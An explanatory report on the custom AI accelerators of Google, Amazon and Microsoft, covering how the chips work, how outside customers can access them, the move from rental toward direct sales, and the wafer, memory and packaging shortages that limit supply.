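# Why large cloud companies have mostly rented out their own AI chips instead of selling them, and what designing hardware and software together requires

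## Custom AI chips and the ways customers get access to them

A custom AI chip is a processor that a technology company designs for its own AI work instead of buying one from a chipmaker such as Nvidia. The best-known examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. All three companies are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale and rent out computing over the internet. For years, outside customers could use these chips only by renting access to them in the owner's data centers, if at all. In 2026 Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centers, and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium from late 2027.

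### What an accelerator does

TPUs, Trainium and Maia are accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do the same job. A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the input by those weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. An accelerator is faster because it devotes most of its silicon to many thousands of circuits that multiply and add at the same time. A host, which is an ordinary processor in the same server, handles the other tasks.

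Training sets a model's weights, and inference uses them to answer requests. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances*, divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and must read the weights and the stored conversation again for each token, which uses memory heavily.

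A rough calculation shows how much decode, the generation of tokens, depends on memory speed. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. At four bits per weight, the whole model takes up 550 gigabytes, and generating a token requires reading about 27.5 gigabytes. Google's TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of memory, a memory speed of 8,601 gigabytes per second and a peak of 10.1 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Ergo would need at least two of these chips just to fit. One chip would take about 3.2 milliseconds to read the weights for a token, but at peak speed it could do the multiplications in about a hundredth of a millisecond. Operators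 narrow that gap by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights is shared across a batch, but memory is still the usual bottleneck in decode.

Designers address the bottleneck with two kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator in the same package. SRAM is on the processor die and is much faster, but it holds far less. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Amazon's new Trainium3SR system pairs the Trainium3 chip, which does the prefill, with a second chip built around SRAM, which does the decode. Dotson reports that Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

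### Why a cloud company designs its own

Large cloud companies can readily get good accelerators from Nvidia, so they need a reason to spend years designing their own. One reason is price. Xie and colleagues describe the markups of established chip sellers as huge, and a company that designs its own chip keeps whatever part of that margin it doesn't pay to its engineers and suppliers. Microsoft claims on its *Maia 200* page that the chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the company's existing systems. The savings have to cover the large fixed cost of design, so this approach suits companies that will use many identical chips.

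A hyperscaler also knows what work its chips will do. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google sized the SRAM of the TPU 8i to hold the stored conversations of its reasoning models. Microsoft (2026) similarly argues for designing chips, models and applications within one company. Engineers call this approach co-design, meaning that the chip, network, software and models are each designed partly to fit the others.

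Saving electricity and gaining bargaining power are also reasons to design custom chips. Microsoft expects its next chip, Maia 300, which is due to enter production in 2027, to process 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". In *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, Deutscher (2026) takes this to mean Nvidia's systems. When Microsoft presented its first accelerator, Maia 100, its cloud chief Scott Guthrie said one aim was a more diverse supply chain, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Unveils Custom-Designed Data Center AI Chips, Racks and Liquid Cooling*.

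Cloud companies that design their own chips still buy Nvidia's. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced plans to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Many cloud customers already have software written for Nvidia's chips and want to run it unchanged. A hyperscaler can replace GPUs with its own chips most easily where it also controls the software.

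### From design to data center

Google develops chips such as the TPU 8i with outside partners. Its architects choose the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory and the links to other chips, and they test these choices in simulation long before the chip is made. A design partner then turns the logical design into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and supplies circuits that few companies can build well, such as the fast links that carry data off the chip. Broadcom has long done this for Google. For the eighth generation, heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* names Broadcom as partner on the training chip, TPU 8t, and reports that MediaTek took the lead on the 8i and that Google was negotiating with Marvell over further variants. The article notes that having several partners strengthens Google's negotiating position.

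The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, which apparently makes at least the main dies of the new TPUs on its 2-nanometer process. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all of the world's HBM. A manufacturer then joins the processor dies and the HBM in one package, a step called advanced packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rely on these few suppliers, whose capacity falls short of demand.

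A packaged chip is of little use on its own. A rack builder, usually a contract manufacturer, mounts the accelerators on boards and adds hosts, cables, power supplies and cooling. The result is a system, meaning racks of accelerators delivered with host processors, network, cooling and software as one product. For Microsoft's planned Maia 300, Deutscher describes trays of four accelerators in liquid-cooled racks of 96, and Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026) puts the power of those 96 accelerators at 167 kilowatts. Microsoft intends to connect 12,288 accelerators in what it calls a superpod. That comes to 128 racks and about 21 megawatts, so the data center needs the power and plumbing in place before the racks arrive.

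Two networks usually connect accelerators. The scale-up network uses very fast links to make the accelerators in a rack or pod work as one machine. A pod is the largest group of accelerators that one dedicated fast network joins. The scale-out network is slower and more general, and connects racks or pods to one another. Maia 300 differs because its Ethernet-based network can shift capacity between traffic inside a rack and traffic between racks.

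### Merchant and captive chips

Nvidia designs its GPUs as merchant chips, for sale to other companies. A captive chip is one that a company designs mainly for use in its own data centers. A merchant supplier must make its chips work in data centers it does not run, with equipment it did not choose, and must document and support them for outside customers. Google could design the TPU, a captive chip, for one known type of data center, one network and one set of management software, and its chip designers could easily consult the engineers who wrote that software.

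"Captive" describes a chip's purpose, and outsiders may still use it. The AI company Anthropic runs its Claude models on both TPUs and Trainium. In April 2026, an analyst in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) still described TPUs as "mostly for Google use, with some usage by Anthropic". By November, Google's infrastructure chief counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Both descriptions can be true because the number of customers doesn't determine what share of the chips they use.

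### Four kinds of access

The least direct way to use a custom chip is to use a model that runs on it. A lawyer who asks Microsoft Copilot to summarize a contract may be using a Maia 200 without knowing it. The customer pays for a subscription or by the token, and the cloud company decides which chip runs the model. It can move the model to another chip overnight if that is cheaper. The cloud company also handles all the difficult work of programming the chip.

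Renting the chip by the hour gives the customer much more control but also more work. The customer brings its own model, written in a framework (a programming library such as PyTorch or JAX), and a compiler turns that code into instructions for the particular chip. Where the compiled code is too slow, engineers write kernels, which are small programs for one operation on one kind of chip. Google supports both frameworks on its newest TPUs and also offers "bare metal" access, in which the customer's software runs directly on the machine, without virtualization. Google still maintains the building and the network and handles repairs.

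A chip can also run in the cloud of a provider that did not design it. This is routine for merchant chips, such as the Nvidia GPUs that AWS and Google buy and rent out. A hyperscaler that places its own captive chip in another provider's cloud supplies hardware to a company that may compete with it for cloud customers, and it gives up control over how well the machines run. The end customer notices little difference from ordinary rental, except in which company to contact when something breaks.

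Finally, a customer can own the system and install it in its own data center. The customer pays for the hardware up front, finds the power and the technicians, and bears the risk that the machines stand idle. In return, it decides who has access to its data and how long it keeps the equipment. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that Amazon intends to begin with ready-to-use systems, and that its engineers are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS did not build and with different types of networking equipment. A supplier may also place a machine in a customer's building but keep ownership of it. Vahdat writes of customers who "deploy" TPUs in their own data centers, which could mean either arrangement.

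### Can outsiders rent Maia?

Google and Amazon openly rent out their accelerators, but Microsoft's practice is less clear. According to *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026), Guthrie wrote in October 2026 that Maia 200 was serving Copilot, OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own MAI models, and that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry would follow by the end of the year. Developers use Foundry to build on models that Microsoft hosts. They get the models' output, while Microsoft keeps control of the chips.

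Two statements from January suggest that Microsoft may give customers more direct access to Maia. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* reported that the chip was already in use in Foundry, with "wider customer availability coming soon". The October account is more trustworthy on Foundry because it is later and comes from Guthrie himself, and "availability" could mean either rental or more services that use the chip. The same month, in *Maia 200*, Guthrie invited developers, startups and academics to preview a software kit for the chip, with PyTorch support, a compiler, a simulator and a cost calculator. Microsoft probably wouldn't offer these tools if it planned to keep outside code off Maia permanently. Still, a simulator lets people test code without the hardware, and a preview of the kit is not an offer to rent machines by the hour. Microsoft's statements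 therefore establish that customers can use Maia through its services, but not that they can rent it directly.

### The chips of December 2026

Google's four current TPU systems are based on two chip designs. The TPU 8tx uses the 8t chip with a different host processor and hardware protection for confidential data. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for models that must process very long documents or conversations. In mid-November Tom's Hardware still listed all four systems as "coming soon", so the access column lists the ways Google offers access to TPUs in general. For Trainium4, Garman's own date of the second half of 2027 is a better guide than TechSpot's estimate of a launch within months.

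| Chip | Purpose | Status | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | Large-scale training | Announced April 2026; coming soon | Models, rental, customers' own data centers (TPUs as a family) |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference, especially reasoning | Announced April 2026; coming soon | As for TPU 8t |
| Google TPU 8tx | Confidential inference, small-scale training | Announced November 2026; coming soon | As for TPU 8t |
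| Google TPU 8i Max | Inference with very long inputs | Announced November 2026; coming soon | As for TPU 8t |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Training and inference | In use; Trainium3SR in limited preview | Models and rental on AWS; ownership planned from late 2027 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Training and inference | Production expected in second half of 2027 | None yet |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Inference | In use | Models and services; direct rental not established |
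| Microsoft Maia 300 | Inference | Production expected in 2027 | None yet |
| Meta MTIA | Ranking posts and advertisements; later versions also generative AI | In use | Meta's own apps and services |

Meta designed its accelerator, MTIA, to run its social networks, which makes it the most captive chip in the table. Meta has also become a customer for Google's TPUs, which it uses alongside its own chips.

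## Which companies have rented and which have sold, from 2018 to December 2026

Google has rented out TPUs since February 2018, when it offered its second-generation chip to cloud customers at $6.50 an hour for a board of four. Google owned, housed and ran the machines. Amazon began renting out its inference chip, Inferentia, in the same way in 2019, and Trainium in 2022. Until 2026, the two companies kept ownership of almost every large accelerator they designed.

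Google sold one small TPU early on, the Edge TPU. It announced the chip in July 2018 and began selling it in 2019 under the brand name Coral, as a $75 USB accessory and on a $150 circuit board. The chip draws about two watts and runs small, already trained models in devices such as cameras and factory sensors. Google therefore had no general objection to selling chips, but the Edge TPU needed no rack, liquid cooling or special network, and did not compete with anything Google rented out.

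### The Anthropic order

The first known order for data center TPUs came from Anthropic. In October 2025 the company announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. That December, Hock Tan, chief executive of Google's design partner Broadcom, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for complete racks of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. He also disclosed a second Anthropic order, worth $11 billion, for delivery in late 2026.

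The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of the million chips from Broadcom and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud. The purchase is the largest known sale of TPUs. SemiAnalysis said that Fluidstack, a small cloud provider, would install and maintain the purchased racks in data centers of TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two companies that started out mining Bitcoin.

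Google's own account of its sales begins later. In July 2026 Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, said Google had delivered TPUs to customers' data centers "for the first time in Q2", according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic ordered in 2025 and racks take months to build and install. Anthropic may well have been among the first recipients, but Ashkenazi did not name any customers or describe the commercial terms.

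Tan described Broadcom as the seller of the racks. If Broadcom bills Anthropic for them, most of the money will appear in Broadcom's accounts, and Alphabet will record only what it charges for its part. Alphabet's reported revenue from TPU sales would then understate how many TPUs outsiders own.

Ghoshal recounts that in April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling TPUs to AI labs, financial trading firms and users of high-performance computing. Google then made the first deliveries by the end of June, and had probably agreed to them before Pichai raised the idea in public.

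### Meta, Oracle and the smaller clouds

Meta's access to TPUs appears to be a rental so far. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing renting TPUs from Google Cloud in 2026 and installing them in its own data centers from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had signed a rental agreement worth billions of dollars. Meta has its own data centers and technicians, so it could operate purchased systems more easily than most customers. It is also helping Google make PyTorch run well on TPUs.

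Google has more recently arranged to offer its TPUs through other cloud companies. Oracle will be the first rival cloud to offer them, starting in 2027, according to Hale (2026), in *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'*. Google also has an agreement with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider, to offer TPU systems to customers. In October, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian presented both deals as ways to reach customers outside Google's own data centers, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. That report gives no prices or volumes for either deal and does not specify whether the partners will buy the machines or host them for Google.

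Google has also approached "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) described a growing effort in July to win over companies that had built their businesses around Nvidia. The effort goes back at least to August 2025, when Google guaranteed up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf, which was leasing data center space to Fluidstack. The next month, The Information reported that Fluidstack would host TPUs in New York. Google was therefore taking on financial risk to place its chips in other companies' data centers well before it reported any deliveries to customers.

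Google's arrangements differ in who owns the chips, where they stand and who runs them:

| Arrangement | Owner of the TPUs | Location | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental, since 2018 | Google | Google's data centers | Google |
| Anthropic's order through Broadcom | Anthropic | Data centers of TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, by SemiAnalysis's account | Fluidstack, for Anthropic |
| Meta's reported agreement of 2026 | Google | Google's data centers | Google |
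| First deliveries, second quarter of 2026 | Undisclosed | Customers' data centers | Undisclosed |
| Oracle, from 2027 | Unclear | Oracle's cloud | Probably Oracle |
| Crux AI | Unclear | Unclear | Probably Crux AI |

### How much Google has sold

Google has not published how many TPUs it has sold or how much revenue those sales brought in. For the second quarter of 2026, Ashkenazi said only that the company had begun to record a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027. One quarter later, according to Haranas, TPU system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth.

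Google Cloud's third-quarter results give a rough upper limit on its sales of TPU systems. Revenue was $30.7 billion, up about $15.5 billion from a year earlier. Kurian said that "the vast majority" of this came from Google Cloud Platform, which rents out computing. He also described cloud growth "excluding the impact of TPU system sales" as very strong, which suggests that Google counts those sales separately from the rental business. If so, system sales and Workspace, Google's office software, make up the rest of the revenue. Even if the platform brought in only 80% of revenue, the rest would be about $6 billion, and system sales would be part of that. If Google instead counts system sales as platform revenue, this limit does not hold.

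The revenue from these sales is not known. It also includes software and networking, so dividing it by the price of a chip would overstate how many chips Google had sold.

Google still rents out far more TPUs than it sells. Ghoshal reports that it was keeping most of them for internal use or for rental through its cloud, and Pichai said that Google's own AI research came first. In October Kurian counted more than 100 "significant TPU customers", but he said that they start on Google Cloud Platform, so most of them are presumably renters rather than buyers. He expected some to move on to systems of their own.

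### Amazon's plan for late 2027

Amazon had sold no Trainium systems by December 2026, but its public statements about selling them grew firmer during the year. In April, Bloomberg's *Amazon Is Considering Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026) reported that the company still rented its chips to AWS customers. The article was based on the annual letter to shareholders from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who wrote that demand was so high that it was "quite possible we'll sell racks of them to third parties in the future".

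By June, Amazon was in talks to sell Trainium chips to customers for use in their own data centers. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on chips and AI models, confirmed the talks at the VivaTech conference in Paris, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). He declined to name the potential buyers but pointed to growing demand outside the United States for computing under local control. A government or bank that wants such control may be unwilling to rent from an American cloud, so AWS would not necessarily lose a customer by selling it chips.

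On the July 30 earnings call, an analyst asked when Amazon could start selling Trainium and how the returns would compare with those of AWS. Jassy was still cautious, giving neither a date nor a comparison. He said a growing number of customers wanted Trainium "separate from our cloud" and there was "a real chance" that Amazon would provide it, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

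On an October 29 call, Jassy said Amazon would start selling its chips to other companies "in late 2027" and expected outside sales to become "a very significant business" (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*). In another account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), Jassy explains that customers kept urging Amazon to offer Trainium outside AWS. Ehsan notes that Amazon named no buyer, price, volume, chip generation or revenue target, and that Jassy planned to review the balance between sale and rental "probably every year". Because Amazon has not committed to a quantity, it could keep sales small if rental customers want the chips.

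Amazon may also sell Graviton, its general-purpose processor, once the Trainium systems are on the market, according to TechSpot. The first systems could plausibly use Trainium4, though Amazon has not confirmed this. In its April shareholder letter, Amazon said the chip was about 18 months from broad availability, which would be around October 2027.

AWS already lets customers deploy its infrastructure in their own data centers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The best-known example is Outposts, a rack that AWS installs at the customer's site and continues to own and maintain. In December 2025 AWS added AI Factories, in which the customer supplies the space and power and AWS installs and manages the accelerators, including Trainium. The sales planned for 2027 will go further if the buyer takes ownership, but Amazon has not yet said how much of the operation it will hand over.

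### The size of Amazon's rental business

All of Amazon's chip revenue comes from customers who rent machines in AWS data centers, not from selling Trainium to outsiders. In April, Jassy put that revenue at more than $20 billion a year across Trainium, Graviton and Nitro, the company's networking chip. By July, the annual rate had passed $25 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's data center business took in $89 billion in a single quarter, according to Ehsan.

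Jassy also wrote that the chip business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it were a separate company that sold its chips "to AWS and other third parties". TechSpot points out that the business is more than doubling every year and could reach $100 billion by the time the first systems ship. Both figures include sales to AWS, which would be by far the largest customer, so neither is a forecast of outside sales.

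Customers have already reserved much of the Trainium supply under long contracts. They had committed more than $225 billion to the chip by the spring, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Anthropic reportedly pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI has also committed to several gigawatts. In each case Amazon owns the chips and runs them for the customer. Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed in April, and customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4.

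Jassy said in July that most of Amazon's new AI contracts run for at least five years. Amazon expects its servers to last five to six years, so a customer with such a contract can use a chip for most of its working life without buying it.

鲍 reports that Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. That is about 6,200 accelerators a day, or 2.25 million a year. The count appears to include Nvidia's GPUs as well as Trainium. A sale of 100,000 Trainium chips would be a large order for a new supplier, but it would equal only about 16 days of installations at AWS.

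### Microsoft

Microsoft has not described a comparable plan for Maia. Jassy said in October that only two companies have both a large cloud and a chip good enough to sell outside it, and Ehsan thinks the one besides Amazon is Google. Jassy has an interest in leaving Microsoft out, but his remark is consistent with Microsoft's later start. Microsoft presented its first accelerator in 2023, five years after Google began renting out TPUs.

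### Chinese companies that run clouds and sell chips

In China, companies that run large clouds sold their accelerators earlier. Huawei operates one of the country's biggest clouds and also sells its Ascend accelerators, in its own machines and through other server makers. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Baidu, a direct competitor that has its own cloud and designs the Kunlun accelerator, had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips that year for 200 servers, in a deal worth about 450 million yuan ($62 million). Baidu owned the servers and could run them without Huawei's cloud.

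Telecom operators have placed larger orders. In 2024 China Mobile ordered roughly 8,000 AI servers built around Huawei's Ascend chips, for about 19 billion yuan ($2.6 billion), from several manufacturers that work with Huawei. In August 2025 it awarded orders worth more than a billion yuan to suppliers of servers with Baidu's Kunlun chips. China Mobile also sells cloud services, so Huawei and Baidu were supplying a competitor.

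Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has at least one large outside user. In September 2025, Chinese state television showed a China Unicom data center in the western city of Xining with about 16,400 T-Head accelerators, more than two thirds of the AI chips installed or contracted there. The accelerators are in China Unicom's building, but the broadcast listed Alibaba Cloud as the supplier, and Alibaba may provide more than the hardware.

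These orders show that running a cloud does not by itself prevent a company from selling its accelerators, even to rivals. But the Chinese companies work under different conditions. American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, so buyers there have had fewer alternatives, and the government has encouraged them to choose domestic suppliers. Huawei had also sold network equipment to telecom operators for decades before it designed an accelerator, so it already had the sales staff and technicians that such customers expect. Baidu and Alibaba had no such history, so they are more comparable to Google and Amazon. Their known orders are much smaller than Huawei's. The Kunlun contracts of August 2025 were worth about $140 million, while Anthropic's first order of TPU racks was worth $10 billion.

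## Scarce manufacturing capacity and the priority of internal use

Google, Amazon and Microsoft want more accelerators than their suppliers can make. In 2026 processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are all scarce, so each chip they sell leaves them one fewer to use or rent out. The shortage limits how many chips they can sell, but it cannot be the whole reason they rent, because Nvidia faces the same shortage and sells nearly everything it makes.

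### The scarcest input sets the output

A finished system needs dies, memory, packaging, optical parts and rack assembly in nearly fixed proportions, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. To find the possible output, a planner works out how many accelerators each stage can support and takes the smallest number:

output = min(wafers, HBM, packaging, optical parts, rack assembly)

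The figures below are invented and stand for what one company might secure for one quarter.

| Stage | Capacity secured | Accelerators it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 30,000 wafers with 14 good chips each | 420,000 |
| HBM | 2.8 million stacks, 8 per accelerator | 350,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 25,000 wafers with 15 packages each | 375,000 |
| Optical parts | 600,000 modules, 1.5 per accelerator | 400,000 |
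| Rack assembly | 6,000 racks of 64 accelerators | 384,000 |

The company can complete only 350,000 accelerators because HBM runs out first. It has already paid for enough wafers to make another 70,000, so buying more wafers would not help. Buying 10% more HBM would raise output to only 375,000, because packaging would then become the limit.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC takes its wafer supply into account when expanding its packaging lines, because the lines would sit idle without dies to package.

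### Leading-edge wafers

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a foundry makes many dies at once. TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers are especially scarce because Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, Google's Ironwood TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to that process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Phones and ordinary processors use the rest.

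The same analysts calculated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of the 437,000 wafers set aside for phones in 2026, AI companies would have enough for about 1.5 million Ironwood TPUs or 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, provided that memory and packaging were also available. That is about 14 TPUs or six Rubin GPUs per wafer.

*Foundry 2.0*, an analysis by the research firm IDC (Zeng, 2026), reports that TSMC has raised its 3-nanometer production target to 165,000 wafers a month and its wafer prices by more than 5%. Larger increases in production take years because TSMC must build cleanrooms before it can install more machines. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC said that new 3-nanometer factories would start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter of that year. One more in Taiwan and one in Japan would follow in 2028.

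These factories may not close the gap. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

### High-bandwidth memory

AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but for HBM they compete mostly with each other. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Until memory makers expand production, more HBM for one of these companies therefore usually means less for another.

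All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the research group expects the shortage to continue through 2027. HBM is also the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

Memory makers could produce more HBM by making less ordinary memory, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that a given amount of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and that the newest generation, HBM4, will take nearly four times as much. Ordinary memory has also risen so much in price that it now earns about as much as HBM under existing contracts, or more. A company that wants extra HBM in 2027 will probably have to pay more than the current contract price.

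### Advanced packaging

TSMC's main packaging method for accelerators is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It places the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon or similar material, whose fine wiring connects them far more densely than ordinary packaging can. Capacity is counted in wafers of this layer, and Zeng puts TSMC's target at 125,000 a month.

Morgan Stanley estimates total CoWoS demand at 1.48 million wafers in 2026, up from 690,000 in 2025. Its analysts compiled the figures by questioning companies in the Asian supply chain, so they are not disclosures by TSMC or its customers. The totals include work done by TSMC's competitors.

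| Company | Estimated CoWoS wafers, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 875,000 | 59% |
| Broadcom, for Google and others | 290,000 | 20% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% |
| Amazon, directly and through the design firm Alchip | 88,000 | 6% |
| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% |
| Marvell | 17,000 | 1% |
| Others | 39,000 | 3% |

These numbers give a rough estimate of how many TPUs and Trainium chips the two companies can obtain. One CoWoS wafer holds perhaps 10 to 20 accelerators, depending on package size. Amazon's 88,000 wafers would then yield about 0.9 to 1.8 million Trainium chips, plus any that Marvell supplies. Broadcom and MediaTek's 330,000 wafers would yield 3.3 to 6.6 million chips, but TPU output is probably well below the upper figure because Broadcom also makes accelerators for other companies.

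Packaging capacity should grow quickly in 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month. *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* (Digital Citizen) cites estimates that AMD will need 530,000 wafers that year, about 20% of total demand. This implies total demand of roughly 220,000 wafers a month, so even the larger capacity could be fully used.

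Some customers are turning to other suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimates that nearly half of the wafers Amazon orders directly go to the packaging company ASE and its subsidiary SPIL. The TPU and Trainium programs have also begun to adopt EMIB, a competing packaging method from Intel, according to Chiam and colleagues.

Industry sources disagree about which input is scarcest. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought wafers had become the main limit and packaging was easing. Epoch AI in May and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* in July pointed to HBM. But on TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". Wei knows TSMC's order book better than any analyst, and he had little reason to exaggerate a shortage that was sending customers to Intel. TSMC does not make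 HBM, though, so his remark does not show that packaging is scarcer than HBM. The scarcest input probably also differs between companies, depending on the contracts each has signed.

### Optical parts and rack assembly

Large groups of accelerators exchange data over optical fiber, which requires lasers and chips that convert electrical signals into light and back. An analyst on TSMC's October call listed network lasers among the parts in short supply, along with the substrates that packages sit on. Some optical parts also compete with accelerators for wafers. For example, the optical links in Rubin systems use signal-processing chips that TSMC makes on its 3-nanometer process.

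The machines that test finished chips are also in short supply. Wei said in July that some customers' products needed so many more testers that TSMC had to shift part of its investment to testing equipment.

Rack assembly is easier to expand because it needs factory space, power and technicians but no cleanrooms. Still, an Ironwood rack holds 64 TPUs, so the 400,000 chips that SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to buy would fill 6,250 racks. A builder cannot ship a rack that is missing even one power supply, cable or circuit board.

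### How companies reserve capacity

Customers cannot quickly get more accelerators when demand rises. TSMC needs more than five years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high volume. Even equipment for a packaging line takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen. Customers therefore tell suppliers years ahead what they expect to need, and the suppliers decide how much to build and for whom.

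Wei said in July that he believes each customer is trying to tell the truth in these forecasts, but that together they add up to more than the market can absorb, so TSMC makes its own, lower estimate. To avoid making chips that end up in storage, TSMC also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the large cloud companies, and checks whether the data centers and racks for the chips are on the way. By October it had sent its own staff to inspect construction and power supply at data centers in the United States.

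Customers can strengthen their claim on scarce manufacturing capacity by paying before delivery. The supplier can spend the money on new capacity, and the customer bears part of the loss if it later wants fewer chips. Epoch AI notes that some large customers have reportedly gone further and offered to fund new production lines for SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

Companies that reserve supplies early have a lasting advantage. Nvidia recognized the coming shortage before most other companies and secured wafers, packaging, HBM, circuit boards and the special glass fiber used in substrates, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, which cites the research firm TrendForce. Google was slower to secure critical components.

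Google and Amazon are already large customers of TSMC, directly or through partners such as Broadcom, so TSMC can check their forecasts for internal use against years of past orders. Forecasts for outside sales are harder to check. Amazon has not named a buyer for Trainium, so TSMC cannot confirm the demand with the buyer or inspect the data center where the chips would go. If Amazon reserves capacity and no buyers appear, it must find its own use for the chips. But if it waits for firm orders, other companies may already have taken the capacity.

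By September, TSMC had given more 3-nanometer capacity to Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*), but Nvidia and Apple still held most of its advanced capacity. Amazon's Peter DeSantis told Bloomberg in November that getting enough supply from TSMC would be the main challenge, according to TechSpot.

### Dividing a fixed supply

A hyperscaler has to divide the accelerators it will receive among its own models and services, its cloud tenants and any outside buyers. In July 2026 Pichai said Google's first priority was what it needed to "compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development", where AGI means AI with general human-level abilities. Ghoshal reports that Google would expand TPU sales according to demand, but within its supply constraints and after meeting the needs of its frontier models.

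Cloud tenants usually come before new buyers because they already have contracts. Google must deliver the capacity it has promised them, but it can decline new orders for systems.

If a company serves buyers last, a small change in its output can sharply change the number of chips left for them. Suppose it expects a million accelerators in a year, needs 550,000 for its own work and has promised 350,000 to tenants. It can sell the remaining 100,000. If a shortage of HBM cuts total output by 5%, the number for sale halves to 50,000. If output rises by 10%, the number doubles to 200,000. A customer building a data center needs a firm delivery date, and the company can give one only by moving some buyers ahead of its own teams or tenants.

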